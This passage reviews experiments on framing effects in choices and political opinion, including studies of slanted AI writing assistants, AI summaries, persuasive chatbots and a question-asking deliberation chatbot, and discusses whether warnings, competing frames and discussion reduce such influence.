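With the wording held constant, people were about 12 points more likely to choose the sure option if they had listed reasons for it first (p = 0.004). Under loss wording, a clear majority chose the gamble when they listed reasons for it first, but people split evenly when they listed reasons for the sure option first. Another 576 people saw a more vivid version of the problem, with sick children and photographs, and the order had about the same effect.

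The researchers emphasized that the framing effect was smaller when people first considered the option the wording made less attractive. The effect was about 40 points when people who read about lives saved started with the sure option and people who read about deaths started with the gamble, and about 17 points when each group started with the other option. But as the table shows, when everyone started with the same option, the effect was nearly the same size whichever option it was. Telling all readers to consider the gamble first would therefore make more of them gamble without making them less sensitive to wording. To reduce the framing effect, the person giving the instruction has to know which description each reader has seen and have them start with the option it makes less attractive.

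An instruction to start with one side may also hint at which option the researcher prefers. The team that ran the disease experiments acknowledged this, but replied that people recognize favored reasons faster even when nobody sets the order, and that unwilling people ignore the instruction. The first point supports the theory's account of spontaneous thinking but does not rule out a hint in a prescribed order. The second comes from the carbon experiment, where the refusals created the selection problem. Whether the order works through a hint or through interference between memories, the person who sets it influences the choice.

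### Reflecting on the frame itself

Another approach is to tell people that a description may be framing an issue and let them decide how to respond. In *A Simple Intervention to Reduce Framing Effects*, Baumer, Polletta and colleagues (2015) tried this with the terms "global warming" and "climate change". Earlier research had found that Republicans were less likely to believe in "global warming" than in "climate change".

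The survey asked some people whether the world's temperature had been going up over the past 100 years ("global warming") and others whether it had been changing ("climate change"). Half the participants first read a short explanation that frames organize facts, define what counts as a problem, diagnose its causes and suggest remedies. They also read that the survey had highlighted words that might indicate a frame. The other half read a general introduction about political opinions and saw no highlighting.

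This is emphasis framing, because a person can consistently believe that temperatures change without believing that they have risen.

Baumer and colleagues recruited 303 people online and paid them 65 cents each. They removed two for inattention and excluded centrists, leaving 179 liberals and 69 conservatives. The table shows the conservatives' average belief on a seven-point scale.

| Introduction | "Global warming" | "Climate change" | Difference |
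|---|---|---|---|
| General | 3.82 | 4.59 | 0.77 |
| Explanation of framing, with highlighting | 5.31 | 5.36 | 0.05 |

The article describes 4.59 as the average for liberals, but this seems to be a mistake, since the comparison only makes sense for conservatives. With the general introduction, 43 percent of conservatives believed in global warming and 63 percent in climate change. The explanation and highlighting almost eliminated the difference in average belief, and this change was statistically significant (p = 0.01). But only about 17 conservatives saw each combination of introduction and term, so the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

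The survey also asked how much responsibility the US government should have for addressing the issue. With the general introduction, conservatives assigned the government less responsibility for "global warming" than for "climate change". Highlighting did not significantly reduce that difference (p = 0.15), but it made conservatives assign the government more responsibility overall (p = 0.04).

Conservatives moved closer to liberals on both questions, so the exercise reduced polarization in this sample. Baumer and colleagues had considered that conservatives who noticed the frame might fall back on their usual skepticism and rate both terms low. They suggest that people instead recognized that the issue could be seen in other ways and questioned some of their own assumptions.

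Highlighting also seems to have done more than remove the influence of the wording. If that were its only effect, conservatives would probably have ended up somewhere between 3.82 and 4.59. They ended up at about 5.3 for both terms, higher than either group that saw no highlighting. Something in the exercise made them more inclined to believe in warming, possibly the explanation itself. It described problems, causes and remedies just before the climate question, whereas the general introduction mentioned only differing opinions. Conservatives may also have guessed that the researchers regarded their doubts as a product of wording.

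Baumer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not certain whether people reflected on the frame. Those who saw the highlighting spent 124 seconds on the opinion questions and the others spent 113, a difference that chance could easily produce. People may instead have attributed their first reaction to the highlighted word and discounted it. That would fit the experiments on sentences such as "girls are just as good as boys at math", in which people who named the sentence as an influence were less swayed by it.

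The exercise also depends on someone choosing which words to highlight. That was easy in a question with two obvious phrases, but Baumer and colleagues point out that a longer text can frame an issue through the examples it chooses or the details it omits. In the disease problem, highlighting "saved" might make a reader suspicious of the word, but that version doesn't mention the 400 people who will die, so there is no phrase about them to highlight.

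## Competing frames and mixed company: political framing experiments with argument and discussion

In politics, people often hear an issue described one way by a speaker and another way by an opponent. In a 1997 experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, people watched television news about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Those who saw a report stressing free speech were more willing to allow the rally than those who saw one stressing public order. Each viewer saw only one report, as in most framing experiments. Later researchers presented both sides or let people talk to someone who had heard the other side. Both changes tended to weaken the framing effect, but the outcome depended on which arguments people encountered and when.

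### Hearing both sides

Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, objected that one-sided framing experiments do not resemble real campaigns. In surveys, they asked Americans about government spending on the poor and about a rally by a group with extreme views. Some respondents heard a consideration on one side of the issue, and others heard considerations on both. Hearing one side moved answers toward that side, while people who heard both tended to choose the position that matched their general political values.

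A model that the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman use helps explain this result. In it, an opinion is a weighted sum, A = Σ wᵢ·vᵢ, where vᵢ is how favorable consideration *i* makes a person feel and wᵢ is the weight they give it. The weights add up to 1, and an emphasis frame changes them. Suppose one resident scores the rally +3 on free speech and −1 on safety, and her neighbor scores it +1 and −3. Suppose a one-sided frame raises the weight on its consideration from 0.5 to 0.7.

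| What they hear | Resident's opinion | Neighbor's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Neither argument | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Free speech only | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Safety only | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| Both | +1.0 | −1.0 |

If the resident hears only about safety and the neighbor only about free speech, they almost agree despite their different values. When they hear both arguments, each returns to the opinion their own values support, without having to reflect on the wording or even notice it.

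The example assumes that both residents already had both considerations in mind. If one argument is new to them, hearing both sides will leave them with a different opinion from the one they started with, and the new opinion may be better.

### Strong arguments, weak arguments and late ones

Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, varied the number and strength of the arguments people read. The main experiment concerned a proposal to limit urban growth. In a pretest, people had rated preserving open space as a strong argument for the proposal and the proposal's economic costs as a strong argument against it. They had rated two other arguments as weak, one about building communities and one about whether voters were competent to decide the matter. Participants read different combinations of these arguments, and a control group read none. A second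 experiment concerned a rally by a hate group.

Strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel each other out. When people heard a strong argument on one side and a weak one on the other, their opinions moved toward the strong one, even if the weak one was repeated. A weak argument could even push people further toward the strong argument on the other side. Chong and Druckman concluded that the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it, and that competition changes the influence of framing without eliminating it.

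The backfire makes sense if competition leads some people to reflect on and compare the arguments without being asked to, so that a poor argument counts against its own side. It is hard to explain if people simply add up whatever they hear. But "strong" here means only that people in a pretest found the argument effective, and such an argument can still be inaccurate or irrelevant. The source can also make an argument more persuasive. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), Druckman attributed the same statements about aid to the poor either to the former general Colin Powell or to the talk-show host Jerry Springer, and the framing effect appeared only when the source was Powell. Competition therefore protects people from a misleading frame only if they also hear an opposing argument that they find at least as convincing, from a source they find at least as credible.

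The timing of the arguments also matters. In *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman (2010) showed people opposing arguments in separate sessions, on subjects including the Patriot Act, an American counterterrorism law. People generally gave more weight to the argument they had read last, because the influence of the earlier one had faded. Opposing arguments that cancel out when people read them together may therefore not cancel out when people read them at different times.

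The researchers also varied how people read. Some rated how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the policy, and others rated how "dynamic" its language was. People who evaluated the policy held on to their earlier opinions, while those who attended to the language moved toward the latest argument. Evaluating each statement is closer to what advocates of reflection recommend, and it made opinions more stable, but the first frame had helped to form those opinions. Lawson and colleagues similarly found that people who saw two versions of a risky choice on one page matched their second answer to their first.

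### How much competition matters across the literature

Amsalem and Zoizner's *Real, but Limited* (2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. Scholars had long used such experiments to judge how competent citizens are and how easily political elites can influence them, with mixed conclusions. Across the studies, framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and a negligible effect on behavior. The effects were small in the more realistic experiments, which exposed people to competing frames.

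That average fits the experiments above, but it combines different situations. If half of the competitive experiments used equally strong frames and found no effect, and the other half used unequal frames and found a Cohen's d of 0.4, the average would be 0.2, which describes neither half. Experiments with competition may also differ from the others in their topics, participants and measures, so comparing the two groups gives weaker evidence about competition than randomly assigning people to hear one side or both.

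Outside the laboratory, competing frames also come with party labels. Bechtel and colleagues (2015), in *Reality Bites*, ran a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum campaign on immigration. Both issue frames and party cues moved voters closer to the position of the party they already supported, whichever way the frame or cue pointed. When a frame makes its opponents more opposed, it has not persuaded them, but their reaction does not show that they weighed it fairly.

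*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) separates the influence of party from that of argument more clearly. In this American experiment, participants read strong and weak arguments about oil and gas drilling and about legal status for young immigrants. When they read that the parties were not far apart, they followed the stronger argument. When they read that the parties were polarized, they followed their own party even if its argument was weaker, and they became more confident in their opinions. Competing frames therefore seem to help people compare reasons mainly when people cannot also tell from the frames which side their party is on.

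### Talking to someone who read the other article

People also hear competing frames in conversation. In *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Nelson (2003) had participants read an article about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech, a reason to oppose limits on political money, or the influence of special interests, a reason to support them. Some participants then gave their opinions without discussion. Others first talked in small groups. In some groups everyone had read the same article, and in others some members had read one article and some the other.

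The articles shifted the opinions of people who did not talk and of people who talked only with others who had read the same article. The framing effect disappeared in groups that mixed readers of the two articles. Discussion therefore eliminated the effect only when it brought in the other article's point of view.

When the researchers contacted participants again ten days later, the framing effect had faded even among those who had shown it. Mixed discussion had therefore removed an influence that would soon have gone anyway, though this is still useful to someone who must vote or sign something the same day. The effects of other frames last longer. In *Getting Real*, Lecheler and de Vreese (2011) tested people at intervals of up to two weeks after they read a news story and found that its effect persisted.

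The campaign finance experiment cannot show whether talking in mixed groups helped people more than reading both articles alone would have. Druckman (2004) came closer to answering this in *Political Preference Formation*, which used equivalence problems, including the disease problem. Some people read one wording and decided alone, some also read a counter-frame that restated the problem in the opposite terms, and others discussed the problem in groups whose members had read either the same wording or different ones. Counter-frames and mixed groups both sharply reduced the framing effect. Groups that shared a wording reduced it less reliably.

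A counter-frame worked without any conversation, so much of the benefit of mixed discussion probably comes from seeing the other description. *Deliberation and Framing* (2018), a chapter in a handbook on deliberative democracy, similarly argues that citizens can get much of what is valuable in deliberation without taking part in an organized deliberative event. It draws on research into "elaboration", the mental work of connecting new information with what one already knows.

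However, as in other tests that give people both wordings, a smaller gap between groups does not show that anyone reached a preference independent of the framing.

### Why a group can enlarge the effect

The people in these discussions gave their own opinions afterward, whereas a committee or a jury has to reach a single decision. That decision can be more extreme than the average of the members' initial views, a "choice shift" that Paese, Bieser and Tubbs (1993) connected with framing. Yaniv (2011), in *Group Diversity and Decision Quality*, compared groups whose members had all read the same wording with groups whose members had read different ones. The framing effect was larger in the uniform groups than among individuals, and smaller in the mixed groups.

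Part of the amplification can occur without discussion. In the analysis of more than 40 studies that Kühberger reports, about 37 percent of people gambled under gain wording and 59 percent under loss wording. Suppose people with those preferences form groups of three and decide by majority, without persuading each other. If *p* is the chance that one member prefers the gamble, the chance that at least two of the three do is 3p² − 2p³.

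| Who decides | Gambles, gain wording | Gambles, loss wording | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 37% | 59% | 22 points |
| Three people, same wording | 31% | 63% | 32 points |
| Five people, same wording | 27% | 67% | 40 points |
| Five people, one of whom read the other wording | 34% | 59% | 25 points |

In the last row, the columns refer to the wording that four of the five members read. A majority vote magnifies whatever leaning most members share, and here the wording determines that leaning. When one member reads the other description, the vote magnifies the leaning much less, but the group is still slightly more susceptible than a person deciding alone.

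When two members of a four-person group read the gain wording and two read the loss wording, there is no gain group to compare with a loss group, so the framing effect on the group's decision is zero by construction. To learn whether discussion changed anyone's mind, a researcher must question the members separately afterward and compare the answers of those who read different wordings.

Voting enlarges the effect in the table because the two wordings put the majority on opposite sides, but it can also shrink the effect. If only 5 percent of individuals gambled under gain wording and 20 percent under loss wording, three-person groups would gamble about 1 and 10 percent of the time, and the effect would fall from 15 points to 10. Groups should therefore amplify framing effects most when people are closely divided.

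Discussion can have effects beyond this arithmetic. If people who read "200 people will be saved" think first of reasons for the sure option, as query theory suggests, a group of four such readers will mostly exchange reasons that favor it. Each hears new arguments, nearly all on the same side, and may reasonably become more confident. Members of a mixed group also hear the reasons that the other wording brought to mind. They may also find out that "200 saved" and "400 will die" describe the same program, which agreement among readers of one version would not reveal.

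### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lottery to study a public question, hear witnesses, discuss the matter in small groups and make recommendations. Political theorists call assemblies and similar bodies mini-publics. In *Deliberative Democracy and Framing Effects* (2014), Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren argue that frames are a problem for deliberation and that well-designed mini-publics could overcome them.

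The experiments give this argument some support. Selecting members by lottery makes it likely that they arrive with different views of the issue, as in Druckman and Nelson's mixed groups. Witnesses from opposing sides supply competing frames, and meeting over several days lets people hear those frames close enough together to compare them.

But the organizers usually write the question and commission the briefing material. Everyone then reads the same document, so the assembly resembles a group that shares a frame on whatever that document takes for granted. The French government asked its Citizens' Convention on Climate, which met in 2019 and 2020, how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030 in a spirit of social justice. Members could argue about measures, but the question had already fixed the target and one of the values for judging those measures.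 A government may have good reasons to settle those points first, but the members' varied backgrounds do not undo that choice.

Giving equal space to each side does not fully solve the problem, because a balanced briefing can still omit a consideration that neither side raises. In the weighted-sum model, suppose a member would give equal weight to three considerations that she scores +3, −1 and −2, so her opinion is 0. If the briefing covers only the first two, and the weights become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, her opinion of the proposal rises to +0.7, even though both arguments in the briefing were fair. Organizers of Deliberative Polls, which survey a random sample before and after discussion, ask advisers with opposing views to check the briefing. This should catch omissions that matter to an organized side, but may miss those that matter to none of the advisers.

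The best measurements are of changes in opinion rather than resistance to framing. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) studied 523 American voters who met for a long weekend in 2019 to discuss issues such as immigration, health care and climate. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. A control group that did not deliberate allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the event from that of the news at the time. But all the participants worked from the same briefing, so they may have converged because they heard one another's reasons, because they shared a description of the issues, or both.

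To separate these explanations, organizers could randomly give some discussion groups a briefing in one wording and other groups an equally accurate briefing in another, then compare the final votes. The event would need to be large because members of a group influence one another's votes. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1 between members' votes, 523 people provide about as much information as 275 who decide alone. An experiment of that size would reliably detect a framing effect of about 17 percentage points or more, but would probably miss an effect of 10 points, which could easily decide a close vote.

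## Knowing about the bias: the slanted AI writing assistant

In the political framing experiments, people read or heard an argument and then formed an opinion. An AI writing assistant can supply arguments while people are still putting an opinion into words, by suggesting how to finish each sentence. In the second of two preregistered experiments reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) found that telling people the suggestions leaned to one side did not reduce the assistant's influence. Other researchers have found that warnings help under different conditions.

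### Essays with suggested endings

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an earlier, simpler experiment by Jakesch, who asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People with a slanted assistant were twice as likely as people without one to write a paragraph supporting the assistant's view. They were also more likely to say afterward that they held that view.

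In the first 2026 experiment, 1,485 participants wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another used an assistant that ran on the language model GPT-3.5 and had instructions to favor testing. As people typed, it suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could add to the essay by pressing the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without the assistant. Everyone then rated their opinion of testing on a five-point scale, among questions on other topics that hid the study's purpose.

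Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote unaided. An average shift of 0.45 points could mean that 45 percent of people moved one step along the scale, or that 11 percent moved from one end to the other.

The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant. As with other emphasis frames, a good argument for testing could change someone's mind for a sound reason, but the arguments alone can't explain the difference. Differences in attention might, since people can skim a list but the assistant's suggestions keep appearing in the line they are writing.

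In the second experiment, 1,097 people who had given their opinions weeks earlier wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, took a liberal or a conservative position depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a person who began an answer about the death penalty with "In my view", which the assistant completed with an argument that the death penalty is unconstitutional. People with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions toward its position, while people without it did not.

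About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

### What the warning and the debriefing told people

Some participants in the second experiment received a warning before they wrote, and others received a debriefing immediately afterward. Neither reduced the shift in their opinions.

Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that the team had told people to be careful because the AI would be, or had been, biased. But the same article describes this as a warning about misinformation, and Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The difference matters because a suggestion can slant an essay without containing a mistake, so a reader who checks it only for errors may find nothing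 wrong.

However they are described, the messages gave people information and perhaps a general instruction to be careful, but no specific task. To correct for a slant, a person has to estimate how far it has moved them, and most participants thought it had not moved them at all. The debriefing came after they had written the essay and gave them no new reasons to consider. The experiment is therefore good evidence that knowing about a bias is not enough, but it did not test whether careful reflection on the bias would help.

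In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, Requarth (2026) similarly distinguishes rejecting a bad suggestion from noticing that one's sense of the problem has changed. He describes a 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which a computer praised people for their play in a guessing game. Players who were repeatedly told that the praise had nothing to do with their performance still rated their performance higher than players who received generic feedback. Requarth also cites a study in which real estate agents and students valued houses after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced both groups equally, but the students admitted it and most of the agents denied it.

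The warnings may have had a modest benefit that the experiment could not detect. If the researchers divided the 1,097 people evenly among unaided, assistant, warned and debriefed groups, and opinions had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the difference between any two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points, or somewhat less after adjusting for earlier opinions. The experiment would probably miss a warning that cut a 0.45-point shift by a quarter, or 0.11 points, but it should have detected one that removed most of the shift.

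### Adopting reasons one has helped to write

The researchers expected the assistant to influence opinions through the act of writing, because older psychology experiments had found that changing what people write can change what they think. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the exact mechanism, and she named three candidates:

- **Cognitive dissonance:** People adjust their stated opinion to match what they have written.
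- **Self-perception:** People infer their opinion from what they have written.
- **Biased scanning:** Writing with the suggestions makes one side's reasons easier to bring to mind.

All three are consistent with the assistant having more influence than the list. Two other findings fit biased scanning best. The roughly 30 percent of people who accepted none of the assistant's suggested words also shifted toward its position. They had none of its sentences to justify or infer an opinion from, although some may have put its ideas into their own words.

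The failure of the warnings also fits biased scanning. People who know that a biased AI supplied part of their essay have an excuse for what it says and less reason to treat it as evidence of their own views, so a warning should weaken dissonance and self-perception. It would not remove the reasons the assistant had brought to mind or supply the ones it left out. This argument is indirect, because people who thought the suggestions were balanced would have seen nothing to excuse, and the warning may not have weakened either process for them. If biased scanning is the cause, the assistant works much as query theory describes, with early reasons crowding out later ones.

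A hiring experiment provides more direct support for the role of writing. University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* reports that evaluators offered a candidate called Jennifer significantly less pay than one called John when the AI's writing suggestions were neutral or emphasized warmth. The gap largely disappeared when the suggestions emphasized analytical ability and confidence. The researchers attributed this to the words evaluators used, not to persuasion or greater awareness of stereotypes. If they are right, writing suggestions can influence pay decisions as well as survey answers, and can counteract a bias as well as create one.

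### When warnings do help

Warnings work better when people can check the AI's advice. In Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people classified images of fictitious tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI gave advice that was systematically wrong for some samples, and people later classified more samples without it. In the first experiment, with 175 students, telling people that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time made them less likely to follow its bad advice and to repeat its errors later. Telling them that it was right 80 percent of the time was less effective. The two statements are logically equivalent, so the warning's effectiveness itself depended on framing.

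A general warning about errors and bias also helped in a second experiment. In a third, people with both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people without the AI. Anyone could check the advice by looking at the colors, but a person writing about felon voting has no similar way to check.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a warning can also reduce an AI's influence on political questions if the warning names the side the AI favors. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' consensus without making up evidence.

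Before the conversation, one group saw no message, and another read that AI systems may show bias despite efforts to prevent it. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. A fourth read a similar message, along with facts and a photograph linking the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to that party. All the information was accurate, but the researchers selected it to suit each reader.

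Without a message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the longer one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23 and 28 percent. Both reduced it significantly more than the general notice did. The writing study may have found no benefit because its warnings seem to have been closer to the general notice. A conversation also lets people argue back, and those who received the longer warning wrote and argued more.

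The AI was defending positions that most academic economists accept, so the warned participants, who resisted the AI more, kept more of their misconceptions. The warning gave them a reason to oppose the AI but did not make them better judges of the evidence. They would presumably have opposed it just as much whether its arguments were good or bad.

### Summaries that stress one side

AI summaries above search results and product reviews can also emphasize one side. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and others had none. Compared with no summary, the benefit version moved attitudes by a Cohen's *d* of 0.25 and the harm version by −0.27, a gap of about half a standard deviation between the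 two.

Benefit summaries had less influence on the attitudes of people who trusted AI less, but the influence of harm summaries on attitudes did not vary significantly with trust. The researchers did not assign trust at random, so something other than trust may explain the first result.

People can also misjudge how much a summary influenced them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products as purchases for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers edited the real summaries to produce positive and negative versions. On average, a summary moved attitudes 0.64 points toward its slant on a five-point scale, and it had more influence when people read it before the reviews.

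Participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6 percent of cases, although it had changed their ratings more than the reviews had in 27 to 28 percent of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that making people more skeptical of AI may not help, because the participants were already skeptical and did not realize that the summaries had influenced them.

Their measure probably exaggerates this lack of awareness, because they asked people which source was helpful, not which had changed their minds. Suppose a positive summary raises a reader's rating from 3 to 4, and equally positive reviews then leave it at 4. Under their method, the whole change is attributed to the summary, but the reader could reasonably say the reviews were more helpful because they confirmed the summary with customers' own accounts.

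### Chatbots that argue from chosen values

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 336 Americans discussed the defense budget with a chatbot. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to argue for lower spending, another to argue for higher spending, and a third to stay neutral. The first two were also instructed to appeal to fiscal conservatism without naming it. The researchers did not tell participants about the steering. Participants rated their preferred level of spending on an eight-point scale before and after the conversation.

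| Chatbot | Average change | Conservatives who raised their rating | Liberals who lowered their rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for lower spending | −0.44 | 34% of 35 | 35% of 46 |
| Neutral | −0.25 | 26% of 35 | 13% of 68 |
| Argued for higher spending | +0.18 | 48% of 33 | 11% of 62 |

People who used the two slanted chatbots ended up 0.63 points apart (p = 0.0002), so an appeal to the same value could support either policy. Those who used the chatbot that argued for lower spending did not differ significantly from those who used the neutral one. Another 178 people dropped out or did not complete the study. If people who disliked a chatbot's argument were more likely to leave, those who remained would look easier to persuade.

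Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people moved away from a chatbot whose values conflicted with their own. Comparison with the neutral group gives little support for this. Twelve conservatives raised their rating after the chatbot argued for lower spending, compared with nine after the neutral conversation. Liberals were slightly less likely to lower theirs after the argument for higher spending than after the neutral conversation. An unannounced slant therefore did not reliably make people resist it, even when their politics might have led them to notice it.

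### Asking for the opposing case

The warnings in the writing study might have worked if they had asked people to act on the information. Williams-Ceci suggests showing the warning alongside the biased suggestions, while people are writing. A stronger version would ask writers for two reasons against the assistant's position before they give their opinion. Those reasons would supply the considerations that the suggestions leave out, as counter-frames did in Druckman's experiments. But some writers might ignore the request, as many Republicans ignored a similar one in the carbon tax experiment.

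Naaman himself uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. This could keep the AI from influencing the first reasons a person thinks of, but his experiments did not test it. Another possibility is an AI that asks questions without arguing for either side.

A fair test of the opposing-case prompt would need groups that use it without any assistant. Listing reasons against the death penalty may change a person's opinion even if no AI has argued for it, so a prompt that pushes everyone the other way would look like protection. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, detecting whether the prompt halves a 0.45-point shift would take about 900 people in each of four groups. The researchers should also ask for opinions again weeks later, because the 2026 experiments measured only immediate effects. If the prompt returned assistant users to the opinions of people who wrote unaided, and did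 not change the opinions of people without an assistant, it would show that awareness can protect people when combined with a task.

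## An AI that only asks questions: the AI Reflector trial

The slanted writing assistant influenced people by supplying reasons. A chatbot that asks questions and leaves the reasons to the user might avoid this. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), work done at Google DeepMind, Li, Qian and colleagues had 1,173 Americans spend seven minutes with such a chatbot, a written reflection exercise or an unrelated video, then discuss a policy in 391 groups of three. The people who had used the chatbot had better discussions. The researchers also inferred that it did not systematically steer opinions, but their evidence for that is weaker. They did not test whether it makes people harder to sway by wording.

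### Why reflection might need a partner

*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) proposed "AI Reflectors", in which a chatbot asks people open questions about a political issue and prompts them to examine their answers. A language model then summarizes the whole group's answers, including its disagreements. Li and colleagues tested only the questioning. Revel is one of the trial's two senior authors.

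Revel and Pénigaud favored open questions partly because polls make people choose among options worded by the pollster. In a table comparing ways of measuring public opinion, they rate framing as heavy in ordinary polls, significant in Deliberative Polls and "None" in AI Reflectors. The "None" fits the answers, since people give them in their own words. But Revel and Pénigaud would also let the model offer arguments, testimonies and contradictory facts, and any selection of these will stress some considerations over others. They acknowledge this difficulty when they ask how to prompt deliberation "without coercing individuals into thinking a certain way", a question they leave to future research.

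The political theorist Robert Goodin argued that private reflection can do some of what discussion does. In what he calls "deliberation within", a person takes in new information, weighs competing considerations and imagines how others see the matter. Li and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries by Goodin and Simon Niemeyer, in which members' attitudes changed more while they gathered information and reflected than during the formal discussion.

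The argumentative theory of reasoning, proposed by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, gives a reason to doubt that this works. According to the theory, people evolved to reason in order to justify themselves to others and to judge others' justifications. Someone thinking alone has nobody to object, so she tends to collect reasons for what she already believes. If a description suggested that belief, she will build a better case for it by thinking more, which is close to what Igou and Bless found with the disease problem. A chatbot that asks about the other side might take the place of the missing opponent.

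### Seven minutes before a discussion

Each participant considered one of three policies: requiring people on Medicaid to work, study or volunteer, letting police use live facial recognition in public, or ending federal funding for public broadcasters. They read a short factual briefing, rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7, and did a randomly assigned task. After rating the policy again, they joined a ten-minute text discussion with two people who had done the same task, then gave a final rating. When possible, the researchers put at least one supporter and one opponent in each group.

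Like the chatbot, the written exercise asked people what their view was and the main reason for it, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone with a different view might reason. Any advantage of the chatbot over the exercise should therefore come from the conversation rather than the topics.

Li and colleagues print the chatbot's instructions in an appendix. The chatbot is "not supposed to persuade the user, change their opinion" or "teach them the correct answer". It must not "advocate for or against the policy", praise or criticize the user's position, or "try to make the participant less extreme". Its replies should be two or three sentences long, and it should ask a question only when the answer would deepen the user's thinking. It can ask how a policy would work in practice, step by step, so that people discover which parts they cannot explain.

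The instructions also allow the chatbot to do more than ask questions. It may "gently draw attention to assumptions underlying their reasoning" and "introduce one competing consideration directly". In the last two minutes it moves toward a summary of the user's viewpoint. The researchers gave it each user's first rating of the policy. The chatbot still selects which assumption to question, which opposing argument to mention and how to sum up what the user thinks.

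### Better discussions

A language model scored every relevant message on the Discourse Quality Index, a scale that political scientists developed for parliamentary debates. A message earns points when its writer gives reasons, responds to other speakers, treats people and their arguments with respect, and looks for compromise.

Groups that used the chatbot scored higher than groups that watched the video (Cohen's d = 0.31) or did the written exercise (d = 0.27). About 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50 percent expected if there were no difference. The written exercise produced no detectable improvement over the video (d = 0.05).

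It is less clear which parts of the discussion improved. Only one of 21 comparisons on the index's seven components was significant, with chatbot users justifying their positions more fully than people who had done the written exercise. Chance alone would produce about one such result. The chatbot's benefit over the video also seemed to depend on disagreement, at 0.27 index points in groups with opposing views and 0.03 in the 88 groups without them. But the difference between those figures has a margin of error of about 0.35 points, so the chatbot may help like-minded groups too.

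One weakness of the scoring is that Li and colleagues used the same model, Google's Gemma, to run the chatbot and to judge the discussions. A model may favor the style of argument it has just encouraged. Checks against other judges are fairly reassuring. Scores from a different Google model correlated at 0.88 with Gemma's at the group level, and human ratings of 89 individual messages correlated at 0.70 with Gemma's.

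The other weakness is that the index gives points for what the chatbot had people practice. A message that ignores opposing arguments gets no points for that component, while one that mentions an opposing argument neutrally gets two out of three. Teaching people to mention the other side is reasonable, but a higher score shows how they argued, not whether their opinions depended less on the wording they had read.

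Li and colleagues describe two participants who illustrate the difference. Both strongly opposed facial recognition because of privacy. One did the written exercise and wrote, "I'm sure it helps find missing persons or criminals on the run", but did not mention this in the discussion and scored 3.80. The other talked to the chatbot, which raised public safety, then told the group that the technology could help the police but that the privacy risks mattered more, and scored 7.40. Both had considered the benefit, and neither changed their initial rating of 1 out of 7.

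DemNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* sets a more demanding standard, that technology should leave people more capable than before. The trial partly meets it, because people talked to each other without the chatbot. But they did so only minutes after using it and discussed the same policy, so the researchers did not learn whether anyone had acquired a lasting skill.

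### More extreme opinions after writing alone

After the written exercise, people's opinions were further from the midpoint of the scale than those of people who had watched the video (d = 0.14, p = 0.041). Li and colleagues take this as support for the argumentative theory, but the support is weak because this was one of 18 comparisons at that stage and they did not correct for the number of tests. The chatbot users fell between the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either, so the trial does not establish that the chatbot prevents the effect. The difference between the writing and video groups had disappeared by the end of the discussion.

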